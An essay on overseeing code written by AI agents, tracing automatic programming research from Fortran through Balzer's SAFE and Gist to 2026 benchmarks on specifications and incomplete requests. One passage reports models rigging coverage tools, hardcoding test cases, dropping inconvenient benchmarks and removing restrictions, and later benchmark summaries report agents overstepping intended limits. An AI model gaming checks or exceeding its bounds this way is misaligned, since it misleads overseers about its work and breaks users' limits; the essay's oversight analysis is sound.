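# Overseeing AI-written code: what earlier automatic programming research teaches

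## What automatic programming tried to do and what changed with language models

Automatic programming is the effort to have a machine produce a program from a description of what someone wants. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. The descriptions machines could accept were first abbreviations for machine instructions, then algebraic formulas, then statements in logic or sets of examples, and now ordinary English. In the 2020s the machine is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict how a text continues. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and change a project's files, run the program, check the result and try again, over many steps and with little human help.

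The engineer who approves a change and the company that ships it are still responsible for the result, and either may later have to explain why they trusted it. Two terms help describe what they have to judge. A requirement is what people want from a program, which they usually state informally and incompletely. A specification is a written statement of what the program must do, precise enough to check the program against. The people who built automatic programming systems before language models worked out in some detail how a program can go wrong between requirement and specification, and between specification and running code.

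### Assemblers, Fortran and a moving target

The first computers ran only numeric machine instructions, which programmers wrote by hand. An assembler let them write short names for instructions and memory locations, and translated the names into numbers. With Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, a scientist could type something close to an algebraic formula, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine instructions. If programming means writing machine instructions, assemblers and compilers both did it automatically, and people at the time described them that way.

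Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, called the goal a moving target. Nobody in their day still applied the term to a compiler, yet they thought Fortran was arguably a greater step than anything after it, because it let many scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, had also struggled to define the field. His definition, using computers to make computers easier to use, was too broad because it included operating systems, debuggers and text editors. He did identify a trend in programming languages, from stating how to do something towards stating what someone wants done, and he wanted it to continue until users could describe a problem entirely in the terms of their own field.

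### Proofs, stored knowledge and examples

By the late 1960s, some researchers wanted the machine to design the algorithm as well as translate it. In 1969, Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, published systems that used a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. In *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025) give the general form of the specification as ∀x ∃z R(x, z), meaning that for every input x there is an output z that satisfies the required relation R. A proof that shows how to construct z also contains a method for computing it, and the systems turned that method into a program. Researchers call this program synthesis, a term that also covers producing programs by search or from examples. The approach worked on small problems. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*,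 a research proposal from SRI, judged the early systems unimpressive compared with a human programmer and attributed this partly to weak theorem provers.

In the mid-1970s two projects, PSI at Stanford and the Programmer's Apprentice at MIT, tried to give computers the knowledge of experienced programmers by storing programming techniques in a form a computer could use. Rich and Waters, who led the MIT project, called these techniques clichés, meaning familiar patterns such as keeping only the positive items of a list or printing a report with a title page and column headings. In one demonstration, a programmer gave the MIT project's editor, KBEmacs, five commands in stilted English, and it assembled a 55-line Ada program that printed the repair history of a piece of equipment.

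Automatic programming turned out to need more than knowledge of programming. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984), Barstow studied the Fortran programs, 50 to 200 pages long, that the oil-services company Schlumberger used to interpret measurements from wells. About a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central equations, and about three quarters dealt with special situations, such as a result implying that the rock held more water than it had room for. Most researchers had concentrated on designing algorithms, which was the easy part here. Barstow's group also built a system that turned an analyst's equations into a test program in seconds or minutes, a task that usually took analysts hours or days. The system never came into wide use, mainly because it could handle little besides equations.

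A third group of researchers gave the machine examples of correct behaviour instead of a description. Rich and Waters use the example of a function that reads a number in octal notation (base 8) from a string and returns its ordinary value, or −1 if the string holds no such number. Six examples might specify it: "132" gives 90, "42" gives 34, "56" gives 46, and "-17", "2.6" and "380" all give −1. A person who saw only these examples would struggle to guess the rule, and the examples don't show what should happen with a plus sign, with letters, or with two numbers in one string. Rich and Waters concluded that examples could help only alongside another kind of specification, or in a domain narrow enough to rule out most candidate programs. FlashFill, the best-known later success, works in such a narrow domain, generating small spreadsheet programs from a handful of examples (Lyu, Ray and colleagues,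 *Automatic Programming*, 2024).

### Balzer's definition and the steps of oversight

By 1985 Robert Balzer had worked on the problem for nearly fifteen years. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, defined automatic programming as a compiler together with everything that has to happen before a compiler is of any use. His definition has four parts:

1. acquiring a high-level specification;
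2. determining that it is the intended one;
3. translating it, in interaction with a person, into a lower-level specification that a compiler can handle;
4. compiling that.

A coding agent combines most of these steps. A person types a request, and the agent decides whatever the request leaves unspecified and writes code in a language such as Python, which existing software then executes. Often there is no record of the steps between the request and the code. Whoever is responsible for the code must separate the steps again, because a mistake in one needs a different fix from a mistake in another.

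Acquiring the specification means writing down what the program must do. Checking that it describes the intended program is a separate task, because a precise specification can still describe the wrong program. Balzer had already made this check its own phase in 1973. He wrote that users could get a different program from the one they wanted because the system lacked knowledge of the domain, because the user had misstated something, or because the system had misinterpreted a correct statement. He proposed letting users watch the program run, in terms they understood, on test inputs generated by the system.

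Checking the translation takes up most of the effort in practice. An engineer can run the code on chosen inputs, have several versions written and compare where they disagree, require a mathematical proof, or read the code and have other models read it too. By contrast, hardly anyone now inspects a compiler's output before running it. One of the practical questions of 2026 is whether any of the code that agents write could also be trusted without inspection.

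### The "cocktail party" description

Rich and Waters called the popular hope for automatic programming the "cocktail party" description. In it, a user who knows only the application writes a brief requirement, a system with knowledge only of programming returns an efficient program, and nobody needs to program any more. Such a system would be end-user oriented, dealing directly with the people who want the program. It would be general purpose, working as well in accounting as in geology, and fully automatic, needing no human assistance.

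Rich and Waters thought this combination was out of reach because a short description works only when the listener knows the subject well enough to fill in what the speaker leaves out. A manager can ask for "a new accounting system" because an accounting expert, then a systems analyst, then a programmer will each fill in what the previous person left out. A machine that took such requests from anybody would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to that. The builders of working systems therefore gave up one of the three features.

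| Approach | Feature it gave up | Examples from around 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | End-user orientation | Very high level languages such as SETL, in which a programmer writes about sets and leaves the storage details to the compiler |
| Narrow-domain | General purpose | Database query systems, with which office staff produced their own reports |
| Assistant | Full automation | Intelligent editors, program analysers, the Programmer's Apprentice |

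The narrow-domain approach had the clearest commercial success. In simple applications, database query systems replaced programmers altogether. But they didn't help an oil analyst or an accountant with a slightly unusual problem, and Barstow's group had the same experience with its equation system.

### Which judgements language models have overturned

Two of the judgements behind this picture no longer hold. The first was about domain knowledge. A language model that has learned from textbooks, manuals, forums and existing programs in nearly every field can discuss porosity with a petroleum engineer and depreciation with an accountant, and write code for both. Rich and Waters considered that superhuman, and in breadth it is. But they were right that domain knowledge matters because it lets a system act on a short request.

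The other judgement, which Rich and Waters made in 1992, was that conversing with machines in natural language was "far beyond the current abilities of artificial intelligence". Few researchers in the field were working on it. English is now the usual way to ask for a program. Rich and Waters had always thought natural language would be valuable because of its huge ready-made vocabulary and, more surprisingly, its informality, which lets people start with an almost-right description and correct it as they go. Coding agents allow this, and they come closer to combining all three cocktail-party features than any system of that period.

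Other parts of the analysis still hold. Requirements are still incomplete, however capable the person or model interpreting them. Users still discover what they want by seeing early versions, so changing the requirements takes as much attention as meeting them. Engineers still need regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Rich and Waters added that an automatic programming system would have to explain the assumptions it made so that users could correct them. That need has grown because models with more knowledge fill in more missing details without the user's input.

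The main defect of English also remains. Rich and Waters pointed out that English has no formal meaning that anyone could use to check whether a passage means what its writer thinks it means. A language model can offer an interpretation, often a good one, but someone then has to decide whether it is right.

They also expected demand for software to absorb any gain in productivity, with people taking on "enormous" applications instead of huge ones. Rich and Waters (1988), in *Automatic Programming*, had forecast a similar shift in the workforce, with end users programming the simple things and professionals moving on to harder problems than before. They compared future systems to a vacuum cleaner, which makes its operator far more productive but still leaves a lot to do, rather than to a self-cleaning oven, which only needs someone to press a button. The comparison no longer fits writing code,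 since an agent can now work alone for hours, but it still fits specifying what the code should do and checking whether it does.

### The evidence that comes with the code

A deductive system produced both a program and a derivation, a chain of steps from the specification to the code, each of which followed from a stated rule. Transformation systems, which dominated research by 1992, similarly rewrote a very high level program into an efficient one through many small changes, each of which typically preserved the program's meaning. Anyone who doubted the result could go back through the steps.

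A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing continuations that its training has made likely. The output resembles the large body of correct code the model learned from, and in 2026 it is very often correct, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it is. The model's explanation of the code isn't proof either, because it comes from the same process. Arnania and colleagues describe the history as a trade-off between two burdens. Deductive synthesis offers the strongest guarantee but requires a complete formal specification, which can be as hard to write as the program. A language model accepts a sentence of English but offers no guarantee that the code is correct. Lyu and colleagues treat trust as the central problem because, although some specialised industries had long generated code from formal design models, there was no precedent for the wide use of code that a machine had generated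 from natural language.

Deduction had a weakness here too. Rich and Waters objected that a theorem prover satisfies the letter of a requirement but not necessarily its spirit. It may produce a uselessly slow program if the formula doesn't mention speed. A model that has learned from human programmers tends to follow conventions the user left unstated, such as sensible speed, readable names and polite error messages. But it may get wrong a point that the user spelled out, whereas the old systems reliably met the stated specification.

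A language model's code comes without a derivation, so evidence that it is correct has to come from elsewhere, most often from tests. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the output with the right answer. The six octal examples above could serve as tests, one of which would check that the program returns 90 when given "132". Tests take little effort and run the real program on a real machine, but they directly establish only how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried. A program that stored the six answers in a table would pass all six tests and fail on almost every other input.

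In formal verification, someone writes the specification in mathematical notation and proves that the program satisfies it for every input. A separate program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. This would immediately expose the table of six answers. But the proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification, and only if the assumptions about the machine hold. If the proof assumes that integers can be any size, for example, the octal function could still fail on a computer whose largest integer is 32,767, because the input "100000" stands for 32,768.

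In a review, a person or another model reads a change before it is added to the shared code. A reader can notice problems that no test or formula covers. If a user asks for the octal function to accept negative numbers, the change is easy to make and test, but the function already returns −1 to signal invalid input, and −1 would now also be the correct result for "-1". Rich and Waters used this case as an example of what an automatic programming system should warn about. Review depends on the reader's knowledge and on their attention, which does not increase with the amount of code.

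### How much code AI writes in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the most recent company figure in its stock market prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude's share of merged code (code added to the company's main codebase) was in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and exceeded 80 percent by May 2026.

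Google has reported a similar rise. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall and 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that engineers approve that code before Google uses it.

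Both companies sell the models they describe, and they may not be typical. EconoTimes also reports on a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 percent of their code in 2025. The survey covers an earlier year and counts assisted code as well as generated code, so its figure does not contradict the higher ones. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

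For oversight, the volume of code matters as much as the share written by AI. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The November prospectus instead measures the average daily volume of code per engineer, which in July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Volume is a poor measure of how useful the code is but a fair measure of how much there is to check. If an engineer tried to read everything in the same number of hours as in 2024, each line would get roughly a forty-fifth of the time. The team behind Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90 percent of the code, has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

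Code review is under strain outside the AI companies too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. They estimated the effects of AI tools using differences in when the firms adopted them. Coding agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

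## Writing down what the program must do

Judging a program requires a statement of what it is for. Rich and Waters argued that no such statement can be complete, and their argument applies as much to a prompt for a coding agent as to the requirements documents of 1992.

Their example was a cash machine. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount, and that the machine then pays out the money. This leaves out the layout of every screen and receipt. For the password check alone, someone must still specify what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects its password records against fraud by its own staff, how quickly the answer must come, and what happens if someone has tampered with the card. A complete requirement would also list every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's computer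 and the communication lines, with the right response to each. The bank also wants a program that is fast, readable, cheap and ready soon. These wishes compete, so hardly anyone could state them fully in advance.

Rich and Waters concluded that a requirement is an approximation, useful for communication between colleagues, and that whoever implements it, human or machine, must make reasonable assumptions about everything it omits. They argued that legal contracts, which people often cite to defend the idea of a complete requirement, are not complete either. Either party can cheat without violating the letter of a contract, and there is no practical limit to what one would have to write to stop an adversary from doing so. Contracts work when both sides make a good-faith effort towards a common end.

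### One small function, several programs

The problem appears even in the octal function described earlier, which Rich and Waters called EvalOctal. In their two-sentence English description, the function returns the number's value, or −1 if there is none, and allows blanks around the number.

Their Pascal program skips any blanks and then reads the digits from left to right, each time multiplying the running total by 8 and adding the new digit. For "132" the total is 1, then 8 × 1 + 3 = 11, then 8 × 11 + 2 = 90. If anything other than blanks follows the digits, the program returns −1.

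To write this program, Rich and Waters had to make three decisions that the English leaves open. They chose to return an integer, although a programmer could also return the text "90". They assumed that a sign may not precede the digits. If the number is too large for the computer to represent, their program lets the arithmetic overflow.

The table below shows what these decisions do to particular inputs, a calculation that Rich and Waters did not make. It compares four programs, each a defensible reading of the same English. Two of them use 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. If their arithmetic wraps around silently, every result in the table that should exceed that limit comes out 65,536 too low.

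| Input | No sign, large integers | No sign, 16-bit, wraps silently | No sign, 16-bit, −1 on overflow | Minus sign allowed, large integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "132" | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| "-17" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −15 |
| "100000" | 32,768 | −32,768 | −1 | 32,768 |
| "177777" | 65,535 | −1 | −1 | 65,535 |
| "200132" | 65,626 | 90 | −1 | 65,626 |

The wrapping program turns the octal number 177777 (65,535 in decimal) into −1, the code for "not an octal number". The last row is worse because 90 looks like a valid answer, so the caller has no reason to doubt it.

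Rich and Waters imagined a system that would notice the limit of 32,767 and ask about it, and a user who would reply that the function should return −1 on overflow. Returning −1 removes the silent errors, although a caller still can't tell a number that is too large from a string that isn't a number. Their six examples would not have prompted the question, because none has more than three digits. The example that pairs "-17" with −1 does settle how to treat a minus sign, which the English description leaves open.

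### What the implementer has to know

Good faith doesn't help an implementer much if they don't know the subject. Barstow showed why by working through how an expert would write one of the oil-well programs. The program had to estimate the amounts of dry clay, silt, quartz and two kinds of water in the rock. Measurements from four instruments gave seven equations in seven unknowns, which a program could solve directly.

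An expert would not solve all seven equations exactly, because two of them, for gamma rays and electrical resistivity, are only rough approximations. The expert analyses the solid material separately, using the two more reliable instruments. This leaves four equations in five unknowns, too few for a unique answer. But silt is essentially ground-up quartz, and neither instrument can distinguish the two, so the expert treats them as one material. That gives four equations in four unknowns, and the expert separates silt from quartz afterwards by other means. A program that solved the original seven equations exactly would have satisfied the problem as stated, but its results would have been less trustworthy.

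A current model may well know that silt is ground-up quartz, but it is less likely to know a rule that exists only in one company's old software. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to new technology. It carried over the rules written as explicit checks in the old code, but missed rules that depended on optional parameters or configuration values. One of the missed rules prevented users from deleting certain codes, and part of the list of protected codes came from a database at start-up.

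Unstated security requirements are a similar case. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines software that people built by talking to a model and accepting what seemed to work. Agents did not reliably raise security requirements that the user had left out, such as having the server check whether a person is allowed to perform an action, and they occasionally relied on invented technical facts. In both cases the program can run normally, with no sign to its owner that something is missing.

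### Whether to expect good faith from a model

Rich and Waters wanted a machine that would try to satisfy the intent behind a request. Developers train today's models partly by rewarding code that passes automatic checks, which cover only the parts of a request that someone managed to write a check for.

There is still a reasonable case for expecting models to fill gaps in a specification sensibly, since they tend to follow the conventions of the human code they learned from. One company, CodeSpeak, has built an early-stage product that relies on this. Its *Spec-Driven Code Evolution* describes a system in which programmers maintain a plain-English specification and a model generates the code, filling in the details that "go without saying for humans".

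The case against this comes from watching models work. *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) reports models leaving out inconvenient benchmarks, rigging the tool that measures how much of the code the tests exercise, and writing specific test cases into the program. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, mentions agents that cut corners and removed restrictions. A human contractor who did these things would be acting in bad faith, whatever one thinks a model intends.

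These observations are compatible. A model gains nothing by departing from convention when it chooses an error message, but a numerical target gives it an easier way to appear successful. It is therefore reasonable to rely on a model to follow ordinary conventions, but unwise to rely on it to serve the purpose of a check that it can pass in some other way.

### What agents do with incomplete requests

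Most of the failures measured in 2026 look more like guessing than cheating. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client (another model that knew the full requirements), and then had to build the software without further help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6 percent of tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. The 6 percent result reflects missing information far more than an inability to write the code. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67 percent after asking questions.

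Those agents had instructions to ask, whereas *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) left the decision to the agent. Each task had three to five gaps, many of which an agent could discover only after starting work, and the agent had a tool for asking a simulated human. With full information, four models from early 2026 solved between 67 and 85 percent of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved between 1 and 9 percent, and the usual cause of failure was going ahead on a confident assumption. Newer models may judge better when to ask, and training can improve this skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, both its questions and its success rate improved.

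An unstated restriction causes a different kind of failure from an unstated goal, because the work still looks finished. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks in 20,160 runs, removing different kinds of information. Without a clear goal, agents completed only 14 percent of tasks. Without the restrictions, such as which files were off limits, they completed 77.5 percent, slightly more than with full information, but they complied with the intended restrictions in only 4.7 percent of runs, and no run both completed the task and complied.

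The last result is partly a matter of definition, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it was never given. But the agents seldom tried to find out the missing rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised the success rate from zero to only 3.2 percent.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and varied only the wording of the instruction. Depending on the model and its tools, agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 68 percent of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9 percent when it used a phrase like "the old one". Agents acted about as often when the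 instruction referred to a shared live system as when a mistake would have stayed contained. The models were small or have since been overtaken, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

These results suggest that a request should state the restrictions first, because an agent is unlikely to ask about them and the finished work won't show that they were missing. The goal and the exact names of the things to change should come next. It also helps to tell the agent to ask its questions before it starts, but to limit how many it asks, because *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions make more work for the user without improving the outcome.

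### Choosing a form

English is only one way to state what a program must do. The table shows five ways to do this for the octal function, assuming that the largest permitted value is 32,767.

| Form | For the octal function | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose prompt | "Return the value of the octal number in the string, or −1 if there isn't one" | Anyone can write and read it | Leaves many decisions to the model |
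| Examples | "132" gives 90; "-17" gives −1 | Easy to check, and usable as tests | Settle only the cases listed |
| Properties | Writing any number from 0 to 32,767 in octal and reading it back gives the same number | A tool can try thousands of inputs | A wrong program may satisfy them |
| Contracts in code | The caller must not pass a number above 32,767; the result is never below −1 | Stay beside the code they govern | Nothing forces them to be complete |
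| Full formal specification | Conditions that fix the result for every string | A proof can cover every input | Hard to write and to read |

A prose prompt may be enough for a throwaway script, but it works less well for a team. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that the same prompt in the same context can produce different code. Without a stable specification, a team that wants to know why a piece of code exists has to reconstruct a conversation it probably hasn't kept.

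Properties are general rules that hold for many inputs. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends them because a tool can check them on random inputs, which may include unusual cases, such as an empty list, that both the developer and the model may forget. Its example is a sorting function whose output must be in ascending order. That rule alone is too weak, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. A second property, that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, rules out such a function.

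A contract in the program text states what the caller must guarantee before using a function and what the function guarantees in return. The programming language Eiffel made contracts part of its method decades ago, and tools can now prove that code respects them. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) note in *Djinnlang* that the programmer may still leave a contract incomplete. For instance, the octal contract in the table permits a function that always returns 0.

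A full formal specification rules that out, but it is as hard to write as many programs, and it is also hard to read. Rich and Waters wrote one for EvalOctal in logical notation and admitted it was far from obvious that their formula gave the value of the octal number.

The forms work well together, so few projects need to choose just one. A sensible specification might describe the whole program in prose, add examples for unusual cases, and use formal conditions only for the parts where a wrong result would do serious harm.

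### Is a detailed specification already code?

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that writing a specification may save nothing if it has to be very precise before a model can work from it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited readers to have an agent build the program from it in any language. Much of the specification was effectively code, including database fields, a formula for the delay before each retry, and whole algorithms. It was a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Yet when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes the program made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository.

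The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026) calls the argument partly economic, because if writing the specification takes the same intellectual work as programming, the hard part remains.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* disputes the slogan because a specification corresponds to a set of acceptable programs, and code is one member of that set. Someone who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres has not said whether it should be a website or whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609. If any reasonable choice would satisfy them, the request is already comprehensive enough. A footnote adds the assumption, which Rich and Waters also needed, that the implementer makes a good-faith attempt. This excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency.

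Regehr proposes leaving the model "zero degrees of freedom" by finding an automatic check for every aspect of the program that matters. A single check is easy to game, so he favours checks that pull in opposite directions. He asked a coding agent to write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a program's data. These functions must never claim anything false, but should claim as much as possible. A function could pass the first check by claiming nothing or the second by claiming everything, but it has to be good to do well on both. Given tools for both checks, the agent produced better functions than Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's research. He still calls zero freedom an aspiration, because he knows of no good automatic check for a program's overall structure or readability. Fuzzers, which test a program on many generated inputs, also miss some security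 flaws.

Henniger and colleagues achieve it for one aspect, the program's output. In their language, Djinnlang, the programmer writes only conditions, and a language model inside the compiler writes the program. Two conditions specify the maximum of a non-empty list: the result is in the list, and no item is greater than the result. The model must prove that its program meets the conditions, and also that the conditions leave it no choice. If pre(x) means that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the conditions for x, the second proof must establish:

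∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

One proof shows that no input has more than one acceptable output. If a programmer specifying the maximum of a list forgot to say that it must be in the list, both 5 and 6 would qualify for a list of 3 and 5, and the compiler would reject the specification. Another proof shows that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. This proof fails if the conditions contradict each other.

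Henniger and colleagues had two models compile a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models completed every proof. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes at an estimated cost of $47, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and $1,026. The conditions did not cover speed, and Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds on hard Sudoku puzzles while Astra's took 48.

The line counts partly support Gonzalez. The three specifications had 70, 81 and 166 lines, and Astra's first working programs had 76, 72 and 187. The specifications were therefore about as long as the simplest code, but much shorter than the fastest versions, which had between 448 and 1,440 lines. A specification still lets the programmer replace a slow program with a fast one without reconsidering what the program computes.

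Even when a specification leaves the model no choices, the programmer may have chosen badly. Henniger and colleagues define a function that reads a number from a string as the exact reverse of the function that prints one. The definition is short and unambiguous, but it rejects " 12" because printing the number 12 never produces a leading blank. A user who expected blanks to be harmless, as they are in EvalOctal, would receive a fully proved program that rejects their input.

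## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Comparing a program with its specification can't reveal a mistake in the specification, because the specification is the standard. The Djinnlang number reader met its definition exactly and still rejected " 12", which has a leading space. Someone therefore has to compare the specification with what people want, most of which nobody has written down. Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, held that people can narrow the gap between the two but never close it.

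Feather belonged to Robert Balzer's group at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California. The group first tried to have a computer turn informal descriptions into formal ones, and later built tools to show people what a formal specification implied.

### Filling the gaps in an English description

In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977), Balzer, Goldman and Wile reported on a prototype that completed informal descriptions. They had studied many real specifications in English and found that these differed from formal ones mainly in using partial descriptions. For example, "Replace all line feeds with spaces" leaves out which text to change, but a reader knows from the surrounding sentences.

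For each partial description, the prototype generated an ordered list of possible completions and tested them against the context. If none fitted, the description was inconsistent with the rest. If exactly one fitted, the prototype used it. If several fitted, the user had to choose.

The prototype rejected completions that broke rules programs have to obey. For example, a step must produce a value before another step uses it, and both branches of a condition must be possible. The prototype also required every operation the user described to occur somewhere in the program, on the assumption that the user had described each one for a reason. It made one decision at a time and went back to try the next possibility whenever the partly built program broke a rule.

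Some of these rules apply only while a program is running, and there was no real data to run it on. Balzer, Goldman and Wile explained how the prototype, SAFE, handled this in a companion paper, *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*. SAFE simulated the program on symbols that stood for arbitrary data. When the program relied on a missing fact, SAFE added it to the assumed input and continued. It ran each loop only once, and after a condition it kept the effects of only one branch. This was much less thorough than a full analysis, but it showed which objects a phrase like "the message" could refer to at that point in the program.

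The main example was a nine-statement description, taken from a real manual, of a system that distributed messages to offices according to keywords in the text. None of the statements specified when to distribute a message, but the first implied that assigning offices made distribution possible, so SAFE put distribution after assignment. Another statement called for sending the message to each "assigned" office, which was ambiguous because offices were assigned both to messages and to keywords. SAFE chose the offices assigned to the message, again because the purpose of assignment was to make distribution possible.

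Balzer and colleagues counted about 61 decisions of this kind in the nine statements, including 22 incomplete references, 18 places where an operation lacked something to act on, and 7 choices about the order of steps. SAFE got all but one right. The error involved a requirement to strip punctuation from each message before searching it for keywords. The resulting program broke none of the rules, but it distributed the stripped text instead of the original message. SAFE had no way to represent an object's earlier state, so the possibilities it examined did not include the original.

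In the second example, which scheduled transmissions on a satellite channel, the rules did expose a mistake. Each entry in the schedule needed a time and a length, but the description left out how to calculate the length. The real specification the example was based on had the same omission.

Two examples are weak evidence, and the researchers warned against assuming that SAFE would handle others of similar complexity. They had also marked the grammatical structure of the English with parentheses, which removed much of the parsing work. McCune's *Building Program Models Incrementally from Informal Descriptions* (Stanford, 1979) describes a related system that accepted fragments of a description in any order. A fragment such as "A is a collection" doesn't specify whether A is a set or a list, and the system left such details open until other fragments settled them.

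Language models now interpret far more varied English than either system could, but the two mistakes in Balzer's examples still need different checks. A machine can detect a missing calculation, but somebody who knows the purpose has to notice a coherent misreading, because it leaves no gap to detect. Balzer and colleagues expected misreadings from machines as from human intermediaries, and considered it essential that users could see and test the assumptions. Asking a coding agent to list its assumptions is worthwhile for the same reason. The list will be incomplete, though, because an agent can't report a choice that it didn't notice, just as SAFE could not have asked about the original message.

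### Reading the specification back in English

The ISI group later designed Gist, a formal specification language with counterparts to useful English expressions such as "the last message I received". But Swartout (1982), in *GIST English Generator*, called Gist specifications "unreadable", like those in all other formal languages. The reasons included strange syntax, a lack of repetition, hidden interactions between distant parts, and no record of why anything was there.

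Swartout's remedy was a program that translated Gist into English. The group built it for people who didn't know Gist, but *Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding* (Balzer, Cohen and Swartout, 1983) reports that the group was surprised to see experienced Gist users find their own mistakes with it.

One of these users had specified a system for managing a harbour. The English version included the sentence "Each port has one pier", and gave each pier one slip, the place where a ship berths. The user immediately realised that a port should have several piers, and each pier several slips. The mistake was an omission, because Gist defaults to one unless the specification gives another number. The English version had to state the number, which made the default visible.

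Fixed rules produced this translation from the formal text, with a few grammatical hints from the author. A language model would write smoother English, but it might write "piers" where the formal text allows only one, because ports usually have several. If it has been given the original request, it may repeat that instead of translating the formal text. It is safer to give only the formal text to a model that did not help write it, and to translate the most important definitions by fixed rules.

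### Trying out a specification before the program exists

A paraphrase covers the parts of a specification one by one, so it may not reveal what they do together. Feather recommended two further checks, one of which was a prototype, a crude version of the system that its future users could try. Since 1977, the ISI group had wanted specifications that a computer could run, partly so that users could try the behaviour and correct it before anyone wrote an efficient program.

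A prototype shows what happens in one case at a time. The other check, symbolic execution, covers many cases at once by using symbols such as "some box" in place of particular data. *Symbolic Execution of the Gist Specification Language* (Cohen, 1983) described an evaluator that worked directly on a Gist specification, without needing an implementation. A theorem prover derived what had to be true after each step.

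The group's example was a machine that sorts postal packages. In the simplified version, a box goes from an input to a source, then to a switch, and from there into one of two bins. Nobody may set the switch while a box is in it. The test had seven steps (insert, move, insert, move, set the switch, move, move), which did not specify which box to move. At the end, every box had to be in the right bin.

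At the fourth step, one box was in the switch and another was at the source, and the rule for moving boxes allowed either to move next. But the fifth step set the switch, which had to be empty for that, so the evaluator inferred that the fourth step must move the box in the switch. Someone reading only the rule for moving boxes would not expect a later step to determine which box moves.

The evaluator found that the seven steps could deliver both boxes correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. The first box leaves the switch before any step sets it, so it reaches the right bin only if the switch already pointed there.

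Balzer, Cohen and Swartout also tried a version of the specification in which two boxes could never be at the source together. When they inserted two boxes in succession, the evaluator reported an anomaly. The constraint is a mistake if packages can arrive at the post office faster than the machine moves them on, because the specified machine would then be unusable.

The full record of an evaluation was too detailed for most people to read, so Swartout wrote a program that selected the surprising parts and explained them in English (*The GIST Behavior Explainer*, 1983). The surprises were conditions that always turned out the same way, constraints that never had any effect, an "any box" that could only be one particular box, and, worst of all, contradictions. Balzer, Cohen and Swartout also found it useful to notice when a result was weaker than they expected. There was usually a good reason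 the evaluator couldn't prove the stronger result, and that reason sometimes pointed to an unwanted feature of the specification.

These tools were laboratory prototypes. Swartout did not expect them to be enough for much larger specifications, because the evaluator derived facts without any goal and would produce too many uninteresting ones.

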